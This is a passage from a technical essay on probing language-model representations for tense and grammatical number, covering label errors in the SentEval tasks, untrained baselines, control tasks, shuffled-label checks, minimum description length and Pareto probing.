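which comes to 2.5 points for Tense, 2.3 for SubjNum and 2.4 for ObjNum. The 95 percent ranges run from about 80 to 90 for Tense, from 83.5 to 92.5 for SubjNum and from 82 to 91 for ObjNum. These ranges allow for the luck of the draw but not for mistakes by the person checking. *TamilEOT* (2026), which introduces a dataset of Tamil telephone speech, estimates its label accuracy in a similar way, from 197 clips and one listener. Three of the listener's own verdicts turned out to be wrong.

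A bigger uncertainty is what counted as an error. The appendix to Conneau and colleagues' paper describes how crowd workers judged sentences for BShift, SOMO and CoordInv, down to the number of judgments per sentence, but has no comparable account for Tense, SubjNum and ObjNum. The main text says only that the bound is the proportion of sentences that the parser annotated correctly. This could mean just that the label was right, or that the parser had also chosen the right verb or noun.

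The difference could be large for Tense. When the parser picks the wrong verb, the label is usually still right, because the verbs in a sentence usually share a tense. For 15 percent of the labels to be wrong, the parser would also have to mistake the tense of individual forms often, which would be odd for pairs as distinct as "falls" and "fell". Perhaps the 15 percent also includes sentences with a faulty analysis but a correct label, or sentences with no clear main verb. In that case, more than 85 percent of the labels are right, and the true bound is higher.

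Some of the SubjNum labels are clearly wrong. Mohebbi and colleagues left the task out of their study because they found many wrong labels in the test set, and they print five examples. The subjects are Zeus, Jess, Lois, Tomas and Justus. Each is one person whose name ends in "s", but the label is "plural".

These errors follow a pattern that a probe can learn, whereas random errors would only lower every probe's score. The faulty labels reward one of the shortcuts that the task was supposed to rule out, which is to treat a final "s" as a sign of the plural. "Justus was an unusual man" is labelled plural, so a probe that takes this shortcut gets credit, while a probe that uses the verb "was" and answers "singular" loses a point.

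Cheng and colleagues dropped TopConst and TreeDepth because automatic parses may not match the way modern language models process text. They raised no concern about the parser for Tense, SubjNum and ObjNum, although it produced those labels too.

### Scores above the label bound

If 12 percent of the labels are wrong, a probe that always knew the true number of the subject would score 88 percent, since it would disagree with every wrong label. To score higher, a probe has to give the wrong answer in the same places as the parser. Let b be the share of correct labels, r the probe's accuracy on the correctly labeled sentences, and m the share of mislabeled sentences on which it repeats the parser's mistake. There are only two possible answers, so

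A = b·r + (1 − b)·m

Setting r to 1 gives the smallest possible m:

m ≥ (A − b) / (1 − b)

The clearest case in the 2018 paper is the Seq2Tree encoder. Conneau and colleagues trained it to turn sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament into parse trees. Those trees came from the Stanford Parser, which also labeled the probing tasks, though the probing sentences were different. Probes on the encoder's vectors scored between 94.3 and 95.1 percent on the two number tasks, depending on the encoder's design. Probes on the best version scored 95.1 percent on both, so by the formula they must repeat at least 59 percent of the parser's mistakes on SubjNum and 64 percent on ObjNum. Even at the top of the sampling range for each bound, the minimums are about 35 and 44 percent.

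Conneau and colleagues reach the same conclusion without the arithmetic. They call the high scores "probably an artifact" and write that Seq2Tree "learned to mimic the parser errors". An encoder of the same design trained to translate into German scored 90.9 percent on SubjNum and 89.5 percent on ObjNum. Part of Seq2Tree's lead may reflect better grammatical knowledge, since training an encoder to produce parse trees also trains it to find subjects and objects, but that knowledge cannot raise a probe's accuracy above the label bound.

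A probe can learn the parser's systematic errors even if its encoder was not trained on parser output, because the probe itself is trained on 100,000 of the parser's labels. It can learn, for instance, to label names ending in "s" as plural. This may be why averaged word vectors score 89.1 percent on Tense, above the human bound of 85 percent. The 2018 paper states that there is "a healthy gap" between the best baselines and the human bounds on nearly all tasks, but its own table shows the best baseline above the human bound on Tense. The excess is just within the sampling error, and a broad definition of "error" would also explain it, so it is weaker evidence of learned parser errors than the Seq2Tree result is.

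If the bounds are about right, a score of 95 percent means that the probe repeats at least 67 percent of the parser's mistakes on Tense, 58 percent on SubjNum and 63 percent on ObjNum. *TamilEOT* applies the same reasoning to its own labels and warns that accuracy well above the label bound would mean agreeing with the labeler's errors. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends distinguishing accuracy on the original labels from accuracy on corrected ones. On Tense, SubjNum and ObjNum, the two could differ by ten points or more.

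Label errors also lower the ceiling. A probe with perfect knowledge of tense would score somewhere between 80 and 90 percent, so a curve that stays flat at 89 percent may already be at its ceiling. The results in *RuSentEval* are consistent with this. The best layers of the five multilingual models reached 87.3 to 89.1 percent on English Tense and 98.2 to 99.8 percent on the Russian version. Mikhailov and colleagues labeled the Russian sentences with a newer parser and removed those in which the target word could belong to more than one part of speech. Cleaner labels are only one possible reason for the higher Russian scores, because the two languages also mark tense differently and the texts come from different sources.

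Finally, label errors make it harder to tell conflict sentences from the rest. When the parser mistakes another noun for the subject, the label can conflict with the majority cue even though the real subject does not. If all the errors in SubjNum were of this kind, they would make up about half of its conflict sentences (12 percent of the test set, compared with 24.1 percent for all conflict sentences). The true share is probably smaller, but anyone scoring a probe on the conflict sentences alone should check their labels by hand first.

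## Layer-by-layer scores in trained, untrained and oddly trained networks

Researchers isolate what a network has learned from training by running the same probe on an untrained copy, which has the same design but random weights. If the probe does equally well on both, the score is no evidence that training taught the network anything about tense or number.

### Random layers on top of pretrained word vectors

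Conneau and colleagues tested untrained versions of all three encoder designs. A BiLSTM reads the sentence word by word in both directions. BiLSTM-last uses the final state as the sentence vector, while BiLSTM-max takes the largest value each unit reaches anywhere in the sentence. The Gated ConvNet combines small windows of neighboring words and then also takes the maximum. The table gives probe accuracy in percent before and after training on English-to-French translation.

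| Encoder | Tense | SubjNum | ObjNum |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-last | 84.9 → 88.1 | 84.7 → 89.7 | 74.7 → 89.5 |
| BiLSTM-max | 89.2 → 89.5 | 85.8 → 90.3 | 81.9 → 89.1 |
| Gated ConvNet | 78.2 → 87.9 | 72.2 → 88.8 | 70.9 → 86.6 |

For BiLSTM-max, training adds 0.3 points on Tense, which is less than the standard error of the difference between two such scores. It adds 4.5 points on SubjNum and 7.2 on ObjNum. But training the same encoder to judge whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another lowered its scores on all three tasks, to 86.7, 80.7 and 80.3 percent. Yet of all the training tasks, this one produced the best encoders for practical uses such as judging sentiment.

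These networks are untrained only above the word vectors. Every encoder received pretrained fastText vectors, in which past-tense forms already resemble one another. A random layer doesn't destroy that resemblance. Suppose a probe could separate past from present forms by computing w·x from a word vector x. A random layer first multiplies x by a random matrix R, giving y = Rx. If R has at least as many rows as columns, then with probability one some matrix R⁺ undoes the multiplication, so that

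w·x = w·(R⁺y)

The right-hand side is also a weighted sum of the numbers in y, so a linear probe on y can do anything a linear probe on x could. A real encoder also squashes the values and mixes in neighboring words, which loses some of the information, but evidently not much, since even a linear probe scored 88.7 percent on Tense with the untrained BiLSTM-max.

Random layers can also add useful information. On SubjNum, the untrained BiLSTM-max beats averaged word vectors by almost four points. Conneau and colleagues point out that repeated multiplication by a random matrix marks each word's position, and they suspect that the design has other helpful biases. A probe with 100,000 labeled sentences could use position to learn that the first noun is usually the subject. By the formula for the majority cue, the untrained network's score of 85.8 percent requires at least 41 percent accuracy on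 the conflict sentences. A probe can therefore beat the majority cue by ten points on a network with untrained layers, so beating the cue is weak evidence of learned grammar.

### BERT with every weight random

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, made a more drastic comparison, between trained BERT-base and a version in which every weight is random, including those of the word embeddings. They probed all 12 layers of the model, which has 110 million weights, using the vector of the special token that BERT places at the start of every input. They published the trained scores and the gaps between trained and untrained scores, so the untrained scores here are calculated by subtraction. Each cell below gives the trained score, then the untrained one.

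| Layer | Tense | SubjNum | ObjNum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.2 / 63.8 | 77.6 / 67.4 | 76.7 / 50.4 |
| 2 | 85.9 / 62.4 | 82.5 / 67.2 | 80.6 / 63.5 |
| 4 | 87.6 / 62.4 | 81.9 / 66.9 | 81.4 / 62.3 |
| 6 | 89.8 / 62.2 | 88.1 / 66.2 | 82.0 / 61.9 |
| 9 | 90.0 / 62.0 | 87.6 / 64.7 | 81.8 / 61.3 |
| 12 | 89.5 / 61.8 | 84.0 / 63.8 | 78.7 / 60.3 |

On Tense the gap is now as large as 28 points, against 0.3 for BiLSTM-max, although the trained scores are almost the same.

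Much of the difference comes from the word vectors. With random embeddings, "winced" is no more similar to "lied" than to "table". A probe can still learn which individual words go with which label, as Naive Bayes does, but it can't recognize an unfamiliar past-tense form. The untrained scores on the number tasks are close to those of Naive Bayes (68.9 and 64.0 percent). On Tense they are about 14 points lower than Naive Bayes, so the probe seems unable to use even the individual words properly.

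The word content task, in which the probe identifies which of 1,000 words a sentence contains, supports this. Probes on untrained BERT reached at most 0.5 percent accuracy, compared with 0.1 percent for guessing and 88.8 percent for probes on the untrained BiLSTM-max. The first token's vector in an untrained BERT is a very poor source of information about the words in the sentence, so almost any trained network would look good in comparison.

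The untrained ObjNum score at layer 1 may be low only because the classifier failed to train. It is almost exactly at chance and 13 points below the score at layer 2. This low score makes the ObjNum gap at layer 1 the largest in the study (26.3 points), even though layer 1 has the lowest trained score.

### What the gap measures

We can separate the two comparisons by writing A(words, layers) for a probe's accuracy, where each part of the network is either trained or random. Conneau and colleagues measured

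A(trained, trained) − A(trained, random)

which is the benefit of training the layers when the word vectors are already good. Jawahar and colleagues measured

A(trained, trained) − A(random, random)

This equals the benefit of training the layers plus the benefit of trained embeddings when the layers are random, which is A(trained, random) − A(random, random). Jawahar and colleagues did not test BERT with trained embeddings and random layers, so we can't divide their 28 points between the two benefits.

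A large gap shows that training made the label easier for the probe to extract, so the network's design alone doesn't explain the score. But it doesn't show what the probe extracts, because training can also make the majority cue easier to read. On Tense, the cue agrees with 95.2 percent of the labels, so it could account for BERT's entire gain. On SubjNum, it could raise the score at layer 6 from 66.2 to 75.9 percent, but something else must explain the other 12 of the 22 points gained. On ObjNum, it could account for about 18 of the 21 points gained at layer 7.

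A small gap between trained and untrained scores is also ambiguous, because a trained network that finds the main verb may score little better on Tense than an untrained one that exposes only the majority cue. The gap also depends on the encoder's design. After translation training, the three encoders score within three points of one another on every task, but their gains on SubjNum range from 4.5 to 16.6 points because their untrained scores differ.

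### Where the scores rise in BERT and RoBERTa

Jawahar and colleagues' scores on these three tasks give little support to their conclusion that BERT holds semantic features in its top layers. Tense accuracy stays between 89.5 and 90.0 percent from layer 5 to layer 12, and accuracy on both number tasks peaks in the middle layers (layer 6 for subjects, layer 7 for objects) before declining.

The early rise can be explained by attention bringing information about the sentence into the first token's vector, which starts with none. This is a simpler explanation than the model gradually working out the grammar. Accuracy on word content climbs from 24.9 percent at layer 1 to 69.8 percent at layer 4, so the vector is still accumulating usable information about the words while the tense and number scores rise. SubjNum then gains another six points between layers 4 and 6 as word content falls slightly,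 and this later gain is a better candidate for grammatical processing.

An experiment in the same study shows that a fairly flat curve can hide large differences between layers. The probe reads the vector of a masked verb and predicts whether the verb is singular or plural. Jawahar and colleagues sorted the sentences by the number of attractors, which are nouns between the subject and the verb that differ from the subject in number, like "cabinet" in "The keys to the old cabinet". Without attractors, accuracy is 90.9 percent at layer 1 and peaks at 95.7 percent at layer 8. With one attractor, it rises from 40.4 to 75.7 percent between the same two layers. With four, it is 20 percent at layer 1 and never exceeds 49 percent. Because guessing would give about 50 percent, the 20 percent score suggests that the probe was relying on the attractors. If most sentences in a dataset had no attractors,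 the curve would be high and would barely show this difference between layers.

RoBERTa gives lower scores. In *MoLEx*, Teo and Nguyen (2025) propose a fine-tuning method that mixes the outputs of different layers, and they probe RoBERTa-base to interpret which layers the method selects. They followed the set-up of Jawahar and colleagues. Accuracy varied by layer and stayed below the ceiling, ranging from 79.7 to 87.6 percent on Tense, 74.1 to 82.9 on SubjNum and 71.8 to 81.5 on ObjNum.

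RoBERTa is unlikely to know less about number than BERT, since it generally does better on practical language tasks. The first token is again a likely reason for its lower scores. BERT's training includes judging whether two passages are consecutive, a task that uses this token's vector, and RoBERTa's does not. RoBERTa's accuracy on word content is below 5 percent in every layer but the last and never exceeds 18.3 percent. Teo and Nguyen nevertheless use the scores to explain which layers their method favors. When they fine-tuned the model to judge whether sentences are grammatical, the method favored later layers, which they connect with information such as tense.

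### Training on strange targets

A network can also learn from text without learning to predict words. Alajrami and Aletras (2022), in *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn*, trained BERT models on the same 2.7 billion tokens of books and Wikipedia with five different objectives:

- **Masked words:** predict the hidden word, as in ordinary BERT training.
- **Manipulated words:** detect which words are out of order or replaced at random.
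- **First character:** predict only the first character of the hidden word.
- **ASCII sum:** add up the numerical codes of the hidden word's characters and predict the remainder after division by 5.
- **Random:** predict one of five classes assigned to the hidden word at random.

They regarded the last three as linguistically unmotivated and expected them to teach the model less about language. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across layers, averaged over three runs. The base model has 12 layers and the medium model has 8.

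| Model and objective | Tense | SubjNum | ObjNum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, masked words | 79.5–88.5 | 75.1–87.4 | 75.6–83.8 |
| Base, manipulated words | 81.7–87.8 | 75.5–88.7 | 73.6–84.5 |
| Base, first character | 81.3–86.0 | 75.7–88.9 | 76.5–86.4 |
| Base, ASCII sum | 79.9–88.7 | 77.0–89.1 | 77.5–84.7 |
| Base, random | 67.9–72.1 | 69.5–74.3 | 64.9–70.3 |
| Medium, random | 79.6–86.1 | 75.0–84.3 | 75.2–85.7 |

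SubjNum accuracy rises through the layers about as much in models trained to predict first characters or ASCII sums as in models trained the ordinary way. Alajrami and Aletras suggest that training data and model size matter more than the objective, and that language models mainly learn which words occur together.

Knowing grammar can still help a model with these two objectives. Each target is a fixed function of the hidden word, so a good way to predict it is to work out which words would fit. The targets ignore some of the distinctions that the probes test. For example, "key" and "keys" begin with the same letter and have the same ASCII remainder, because the code for "s" is 115, a multiple of 5. But "is" and "are" differ on both measures, so a model benefits from knowing the subject's number when one of them is hidden. The similar scores therefore show that a model can reach this level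 on SubjNum without predicting whole words, but not that it can do so without any knowledge of grammar.

Random targets would be a better test. In the base model trained on them, SubjNum accuracy rises only from about 70 to 74 percent, but the model's low scores may reflect slow training more than the lack of anything to learn. Alajrami and Aletras trained it with a learning rate of 0.000005, a twentieth of the rate for ordinary masked-word training. In the medium and small models, they used the same rate for both objectives, and the models trained on random targets score close to those trained on the other objectives. The medium model trained on random targets even has the highest ObjNum score of the five medium models.

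The medium model's ObjNum curve starts at 75.2 percent, peaks at 85.7 percent in layer 5 and falls to 82.2 percent in layer 8. The model was trained on random targets, which can't reward it for finding the object or for learning which words occur together. Yet many researchers would take a curve of this shape in an ordinary language model as a sign that the middle layers compute sentence structure.

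It is unclear what the model did learn. Training may have made word pieces, including endings, and their positions easier to read from the first token's vector, and the probe may have learned to predict the labels from these.

### Scores during training

Researchers can also probe a network at several points during training, which avoids having to choose an artificial baseline. Conneau and colleagues did this for their translation encoders. Probing accuracy on most tasks flattened early, while translation quality kept improving.

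Language models behave similarly. In *Is neural language acquisition similar to natural?*, Voloshina, Serikov and Shavrina (2022) ran the SubjNum task on checkpoints, copies saved during training, of a BERT model and a small T5. They used a linear classifier on the averaged token vectors. Accuracy rose early and leveled off before 600,000 training steps. Li and Subramani probed checkpoints of two larger models, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B, for the inflection of individual words. Accuracy was already high at the earliest checkpoints and improved only slightly afterwards.

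The early plateau is a ceiling effect during training. Once the score levels off, it no longer reflects what the network learns later. We can't use the plateau to decide which explanation of the high score is right, because a network could learn common word endings, and with them the majority cue, just as early as it learns to find the subject.

### Does the flat ceiling depend on the model, the vector or the probe?

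The BERT and RoBERTa curves don't show the ceiling effects that Cheng and colleagues reported, so the datasets alone don't produce a flat ceiling in every model. The studies differ in several ways, but some comparisons within them help separate the causes.

Size makes little difference among small models. With ordinary masked-word training, the best layers of Alajrami and Aletras's 4-, 8- and 12-layer models scored 83.5, 83.7 and 83.8 percent on ObjNum, and 83.5, 86.7 and 87.4 percent on SubjNum. All three are far smaller than the models Cheng and colleagues used, so size could matter more in larger models.

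The type of probe also made little difference in the 2018 results. For BiLSTM-max trained on French translation, replacing the small neural network with a linear probe lowered the scores by one to three points.

The choice of vector can matter more. The untrained BiLSTM-last and BiLSTM-max differ only in how they form the sentence vector, but their ObjNum scores are seven points apart. Results from BERT also suggest this. Li and Subramani gave the probe the vector of the word itself and found inflection easy to read at every layer, in BERT as well as in models with 8 billion weights. When Jawahar and colleagues used the first token's vector instead, Tense accuracy started at 82 percent and took several layers to reach 90. The tasks differ as well, but a model can evidently mark tense on the verb from the first layer, while the sentence vector acquires it only in later layers.

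Li and Subramani extended their study to 25 models and six languages. Linear probes exceeded 90 percent accuracy at most depths in English, Chinese, German, French and Russian. In Turkish, where one word can carry many endings, accuracy was around 80 to 90 percent. Most errors involved rare categories, such as comparatives and uncommon verb forms. They did not separately examine words whose form is ambiguous, such as "put", which can be present or past.

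The representations change a great deal from layer to layer, even though these curves are flat. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, Li and Subramani found that a few directions account for over 90 percent of the variation among vectors in the middle layers, and that the vectors spread out again near the end. Some individual values in the middle of Qwen2.5-1.5B reach about 8,000, compared with 30 or 40 in a Llama model. Probe accuracy on inflection stays high throughout, so equal scores at two layers don't mean that the layers represent tense or number in the same way.

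## Random-label controls and measures of probe effort

A probe trained on 100,000 labeled sentences can learn a lot by itself, so part of a high score on Tense could come from the probe rather than the vectors it takes as input. Researchers check for this by training the probe on arbitrary labels, or by measuring how much training data or how large a probe is needed to reach a given score.

### Control tasks and selectivity

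The best-known check comes from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Hewitt and Liang worked mainly with part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe receives a word's vector and chooses among 45 tags. They built a control task like this:

1. Draw one tag at random for each distinct word in the vocabulary, with common tags more likely than rare ones.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the context. "Keys" might be an adverb throughout.
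3. Train a new probe of the same design on the same vectors with these labels, and test it on new sentences.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. The difference is the selectivity.

The arbitrary tags have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe has to identify the word from its vector and output the tag it learned for that word. It can do this on new sentences because most of their words also occur in the training sentences.

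The table gives results, in percent, for the first layer of ELMo, a two-layer language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 21 on the arbitrary one. On the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one large hidden layer did slightly better with arbitrary targets (93.0) than with real ones (92.3). Very small hidden layers, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and less training data all raised selectivity on tagging. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably raise it.

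Hewitt and Liang also compared the errors of the two kinds of probe. The large probe often tagged singular names as plural, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", and the linear probe did so much less often. They suggest that the large probe had combined a final "s" with signs of a proper noun. A probe that makes the same mistake on SubjNum can be scored as correct, because the labels count Zeus and Justus as plural.

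Selectivity can distinguish layers whose accuracies are close. With a linear probe, accuracy was 97.2 percent on ELMo's first layer, 96.6 on its second and 96.3 on an untrained network over ELMo's word vectors. Selectivity was 26.0, 31.4 and 20.6 respectively. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so a probe there has to rely more on something else.

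A weakness of this reading is that a layer can become more selective just by losing information about words. Those figures imply control scores of 71.2, 65.2 and 75.7 percent, with the same probe each time. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) traces this problem to the assumption that arbitrary labels measure the probe alone. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.5 percent on arbitrary tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the study, although the study's other tests indicated the opposite. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel and colleagues object to the task itself. In a control task, "love" is always a noun or always a verb, and the best possible model is "a pure memorizer" that guesses the most common tag for unfamiliar words.

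Li and Subramani used the same kind of control in their study of newer models. Selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6 for inflection (on a scale where perfect accuracy is 1) and close to zero for a word's base form. A word's form nearly determines its base form, so the real task and the control task both amount to looking up the word. This is a simpler explanation of the second result than the surface correlations Li and Subramani propose. Larger probes had lower selectivity because they memorized the random labels better. Li and Subramani read this as a sign of "spurious correlations", but random labels don't correlate with anything.

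Hewitt and Liang's recipe doesn't transfer directly to Tense. If we assigned each main verb a random label, no probe could beat chance on the test sentences, because none of their main verbs is the main verb of a training sentence. Conneau and colleagues built this separation into the data as a safeguard, and it already prevents the kind of memorisation that this control task measures.

### What shuffled labels can and cannot rule out

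As a simpler check, Cheng and colleagues shuffled the labels across sentences in both the training and test data, then retrained their 200-unit probes. Accuracy stayed at chance in every layer of every model. They concluded that the probe was not simply memorising arbitrary patterns, and that accuracy was "in our case equivalent to selectivity".

The equivalence holds as arithmetic. If control accuracy is always 50 percent on a two-class task, selectivity is accuracy minus 50, and it ranks layers exactly as accuracy does. But the result at chance says little about the probe, because no probe could have done better. If a probe answers "past" for a share p of the test sentences, its expected accuracy against shuffled, balanced labels is

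p · ½ + (1 − p) · ½ = ½

for any p. A probe that had memorised all 100,000 training labels would also score 50 percent. Hewitt and Liang's control scores can vary because they randomize labels by word, and words recur. Sentences hardly ever do.

A capacity to memorise shows up in training accuracy instead, so in *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues use a probe's accuracy on shuffled training labels as a measure of its complexity. In *Inferring continuous cognitive traits from limited neuroimaging data* (2026), for example, a network learned to predict test scores from brain scans. When the scores were shuffled, its error on the training data kept falling while its error on new people moved toward chance.

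Memorising individual sentences still can't explain a high score on the real labels, since the test sentences are new. What remains open is whether the probe generalizes from the property or from a cue, and shuffling can't settle that. Here is an invented dataset of four sentences:

| Sentence | Main verb | Other verb | Real label | Shuffled label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora laughed when the kettle whistled. | past | past | past | past |
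| The boy ran because the dog barked. | past | past | past | present |
| Nora laughs when the kettle whistles. | present | present | present | past |
| The boy runs because the dog barks. | present | present | present | present |

A probe that reads the main verb gets four out of four with the real labels and two out of four with the shuffled ones, and so does a probe that reads only the other verb. Both fall from perfect accuracy to chance because shuffling breaks the link between the label and everything in the sentence, including the main verb. We therefore can't use the drop to determine which verb a probe reads.

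A random-label control tests whether a probe's performance depends on the match between labels and representations, rather than on label balance or the fitting procedure alone. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) interprets its control this way, but researchers often draw broader conclusions. *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (2025) cites a random-label control as evidence that its probes do not exploit spurious correlations. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that shuffling the labels brought its probes close to chance, and infers that they had detected the signal and "not spurious structure in the hidden states".

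Cheng and colleagues dropped Tense, SubjNum and ObjNum because of possible spurious correlations, even though their probes had stayed at chance on shuffled labels. That check can't rule out spurious correlations in the tasks they kept either.

### Shuffling the labels while keeping a cue

Shuffling labels is more informative if it preserves the suspected cue. Miaschi, Alzetta and colleagues (2021) did this with sentence length in *Probing Tasks Under Pressure*. They took 21,991 Italian sentences of 10 to 30 tokens and trained a linear model on BERT's first-token vector to predict 77 numerical features, such as the depth of the parse tree. They then altered the target values, either by exchanging real values between sentences (the "swapped" datasets) or by drawing values between the feature's minimum and maximum (the "random" datasets). Each type had three versions: unrestricted, restricted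 to sentences of similar length, and restricted to sentences of the same length.

With the real values, the average correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.66. The probe predicted the altered values far less well, and Miaschi and colleagues conclude that it relies on linguistic knowledge. The toy dataset shows why the unrestricted versions don't support that conclusion. The restricted versions are more useful. When values moved only between sentences of similar length, the probe regained some of its accuracy, most of all on tree structure and subordination, which depend heavily on length. That part of its accuracy requires no syntactic information beyond what length predicts. In both the real data and the restricted versions, the probe was most accurate on the share of words that are the root of the sentence. Since a sentence has one root, this share is little more than one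 divided by the sentence's length.

Miaschi and colleagues included tense and number among their features, but as distributions over all the verbs in a sentence. These distributions are closer to the majority cue than to the tense of the main verb.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the idea to a classification task. Its probes predict whether patching a hidden state from a model's written reasoning (copying it into another run) will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could use position as a cue. One control shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels still beat their controls in all 50 cases. The average margins were 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, on a measure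 where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

We could do the same for Tense by sorting the sentences into mostly past and mostly present and shuffling the labels within each group. If the majority cue is equally reliable in both groups, a control probe could still score 95.2 percent by using it. A probe that relied only on that cue would have zero selectivity, while a perfect probe's selectivity would equal the share of conflict sentences, which is only 4.8 points on Tense but more than 20 on SubjNum and ObjNum.

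A real score of 97 percent on Tense would leave a gap of 1.8 points, which is small but more than six times its standard error on 10,000 test sentences. This control would also be better than simply comparing the score with the 95.2 percent share, because the control probe has to read the cue from the same vectors, with whatever errors that involves. It would hold only one cue fixed, so a positive result could still come from determiners, verb agreement or word order.

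### Description length

Probes on two layers can reach the same accuracy but need different numbers of training examples to do so. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this difference in bits. In their setup, Alice has the vectors and their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice must send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She needs fewer bits when the probe predicts the labels better from the vectors.

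In the online version, Alice sends the labels in blocks. For the first block neither of them has a trained probe, so each label costs log₂ K bits, where K is the number of classes. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its probabilities to encode the next block, and they repeat this until Bob has everything. If the blocks end at t₁, t₂, …, t_S, and θᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples, the code length is

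L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ₌₁^(S−1) log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their vectors)

Voita and Titov's first block is 0.1 percent of the data, and the total sent roughly doubles with each block until it reaches 100 percent. For the 100,000 training sentences of Tense, the first block would contain 100 sentences and take 100 bits, and a code without a probe would use 100,000 bits for the full set.

Suppose that probes on two layers both end up with 97 percent accuracy and a loss of 0.19 bits per label. On one layer the probe reaches this level after 1,600 sentences and on the other after 25,000, and before that it is guessing, at 1 bit per label. The code lengths are then

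1,600 + 98,400 × 0.19 ≈ 20,300 bits

25,000 + 75,000 × 0.19 ≈ 39,300 bits

Accuracy after full training is a tie, but one code is almost twice as long as the other.

The differences Voita and Titov measured were smaller but still clear. In part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, probes on the first and second layers scored 97.5 and 97.3 percent, with code lengths of 96,000 and 115,000 bits. Which layer had the higher accuracy depended on the probe's random initialization, but the code lengths stayed well apart. Probes on the embedding layer were more accurate with arbitrary tags than with real ones (96.3 against 93.7 percent), but the code was much longer (302,000 against 173,000 bits).

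They tried a second code in which Alice sends the probe's weights along with the labels, so a more complicated probe makes the message longer. Training under this code removes units that the probe doesn't need. For ELMo's first layer, it left 55 and 35 units in the probe's two later layers when the probe was trained on the real tags, and 272 and 260 when it was trained on the arbitrary ones. The two codes ranked ELMo's layers in the same order.

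Models can still tie when probes are scored by code length. *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) applied the online code to versions of CoVe, an encoder trained on translation, and found that versions with quite different losses (from 1.9 to 2.5) had indistinguishable code lengths on a phrase-structure task.

For Tense, the larger problem is that a cue can be easy to learn. A probe might learn the majority cue from one layer after 200 sentences and never improve further. At 95.2 percent accuracy, the loss would be about 0.28 bits per label and the whole code would take about 28,000 bits. From another layer, the probe might learn to find the main verb with 99 percent accuracy, but only after 25,000 sentences of guessing. That code would take about 31,000 bits, so the layer that offers only the cue would have the shorter code. Description length can separate layers that are tied at the accuracy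 ceiling, but it measures how quickly a probe learns to predict the label, whatever information the probe uses.

### Pareto probing and harder tasks

Description length combines accuracy and effort in one number. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues measure them separately. They train many probes of different sizes on each representation and plot accuracy against complexity. The probes that no other probe beats on both form the Pareto frontier. One representation is clearly better than another if its frontier is higher at every level of complexity. The area under the frontier, which they call the hypervolume, is a summary score.

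Pimentel and colleagues found that simple probes labeled parts of speech about as well as complex ones. In English, looking up each word's label in the training data gave the right answer 86 percent of the time. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, fastText vectors and one-hot vectors beat BERT at every level of complexity on one of the measures. Pimentel and colleagues blame the task rather than BERT's knowledge of grammar, and argue that researchers should replace such "toyish" tasks with harder ones.

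They proposed full dependency parsing instead, and BERT did much better on it than one-hot vectors. In English, the hypervolume was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot vectors. BERT also led in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but fastText was slightly ahead in Marathi (0.27 against 0.25).

This is a good reason to replace Tense when comparing layers or models, even without evidence that the scores come from a spurious correlation. But a harder task isn't necessarily less confounded. Miaschi and colleagues' results on tree structure show that a crude cue like sentence length can help with features that sound syntactic. The added difficulty is useful here only if it lies in finding the main verb, the subject or the object. Asking for the exact form of the main verb, for instance, would lower the scores without requiring a probe to distinguish that verb from the others any more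 often.

### Could the probe be learning from the words alone?

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, argue that none of these methods can establish that representations contain linguistic structure. Under their rival explanation, the context-only hypothesis, a probe on a word's vector uses only the identity of the neighboring words.

They first showed that a word's BERT vector contains information about neighboring words. A probe with 64 hidden units was trained to predict a neighbor from the vector, choosing among 8,282 possibilities. At the best layers, it correctly identified the next word 62.3 percent of the time, the previous word 51.2 percent, and words two steps away 24.2 percent. In the embedding layer, the figures were between 6 and 12 percent. A probe that can recover neighboring words might itself learn the grammar from the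 labeled examples.

Kunz and Kuhlmann then go through the usual baselines. Random word vectors and random targets test only memorization. Embeddings without context lack the neighboring words, so beating them doesn't refute the hypothesis. An untrained network mixes in context, but a trained one might preserve information about the neighboring words better. To isolate linguistic structure, we would need a baseline equal to the representation minus that structure, and nobody knows how to build one without already understanding the representation.

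Their case against restricted probes is partly experimental. If BERT's sixth layer encodes grammatical relations, its advantage over the embedding layer should grow as training data shrinks. Instead, its advantage shrank, and the embedding layer did better with up to 1,024 examples for naming the relation between two words and up to 512 for deciding whether two words are related. The probe seems to learn simple clues first, such as "the" belonging to a noun, and word identity is clearest in the embeddings. With ELMo, joining each embedding to a copy of itself, which adds no information, was enough to put the embeddings ahead of the first layer with up to 2,048 examples.

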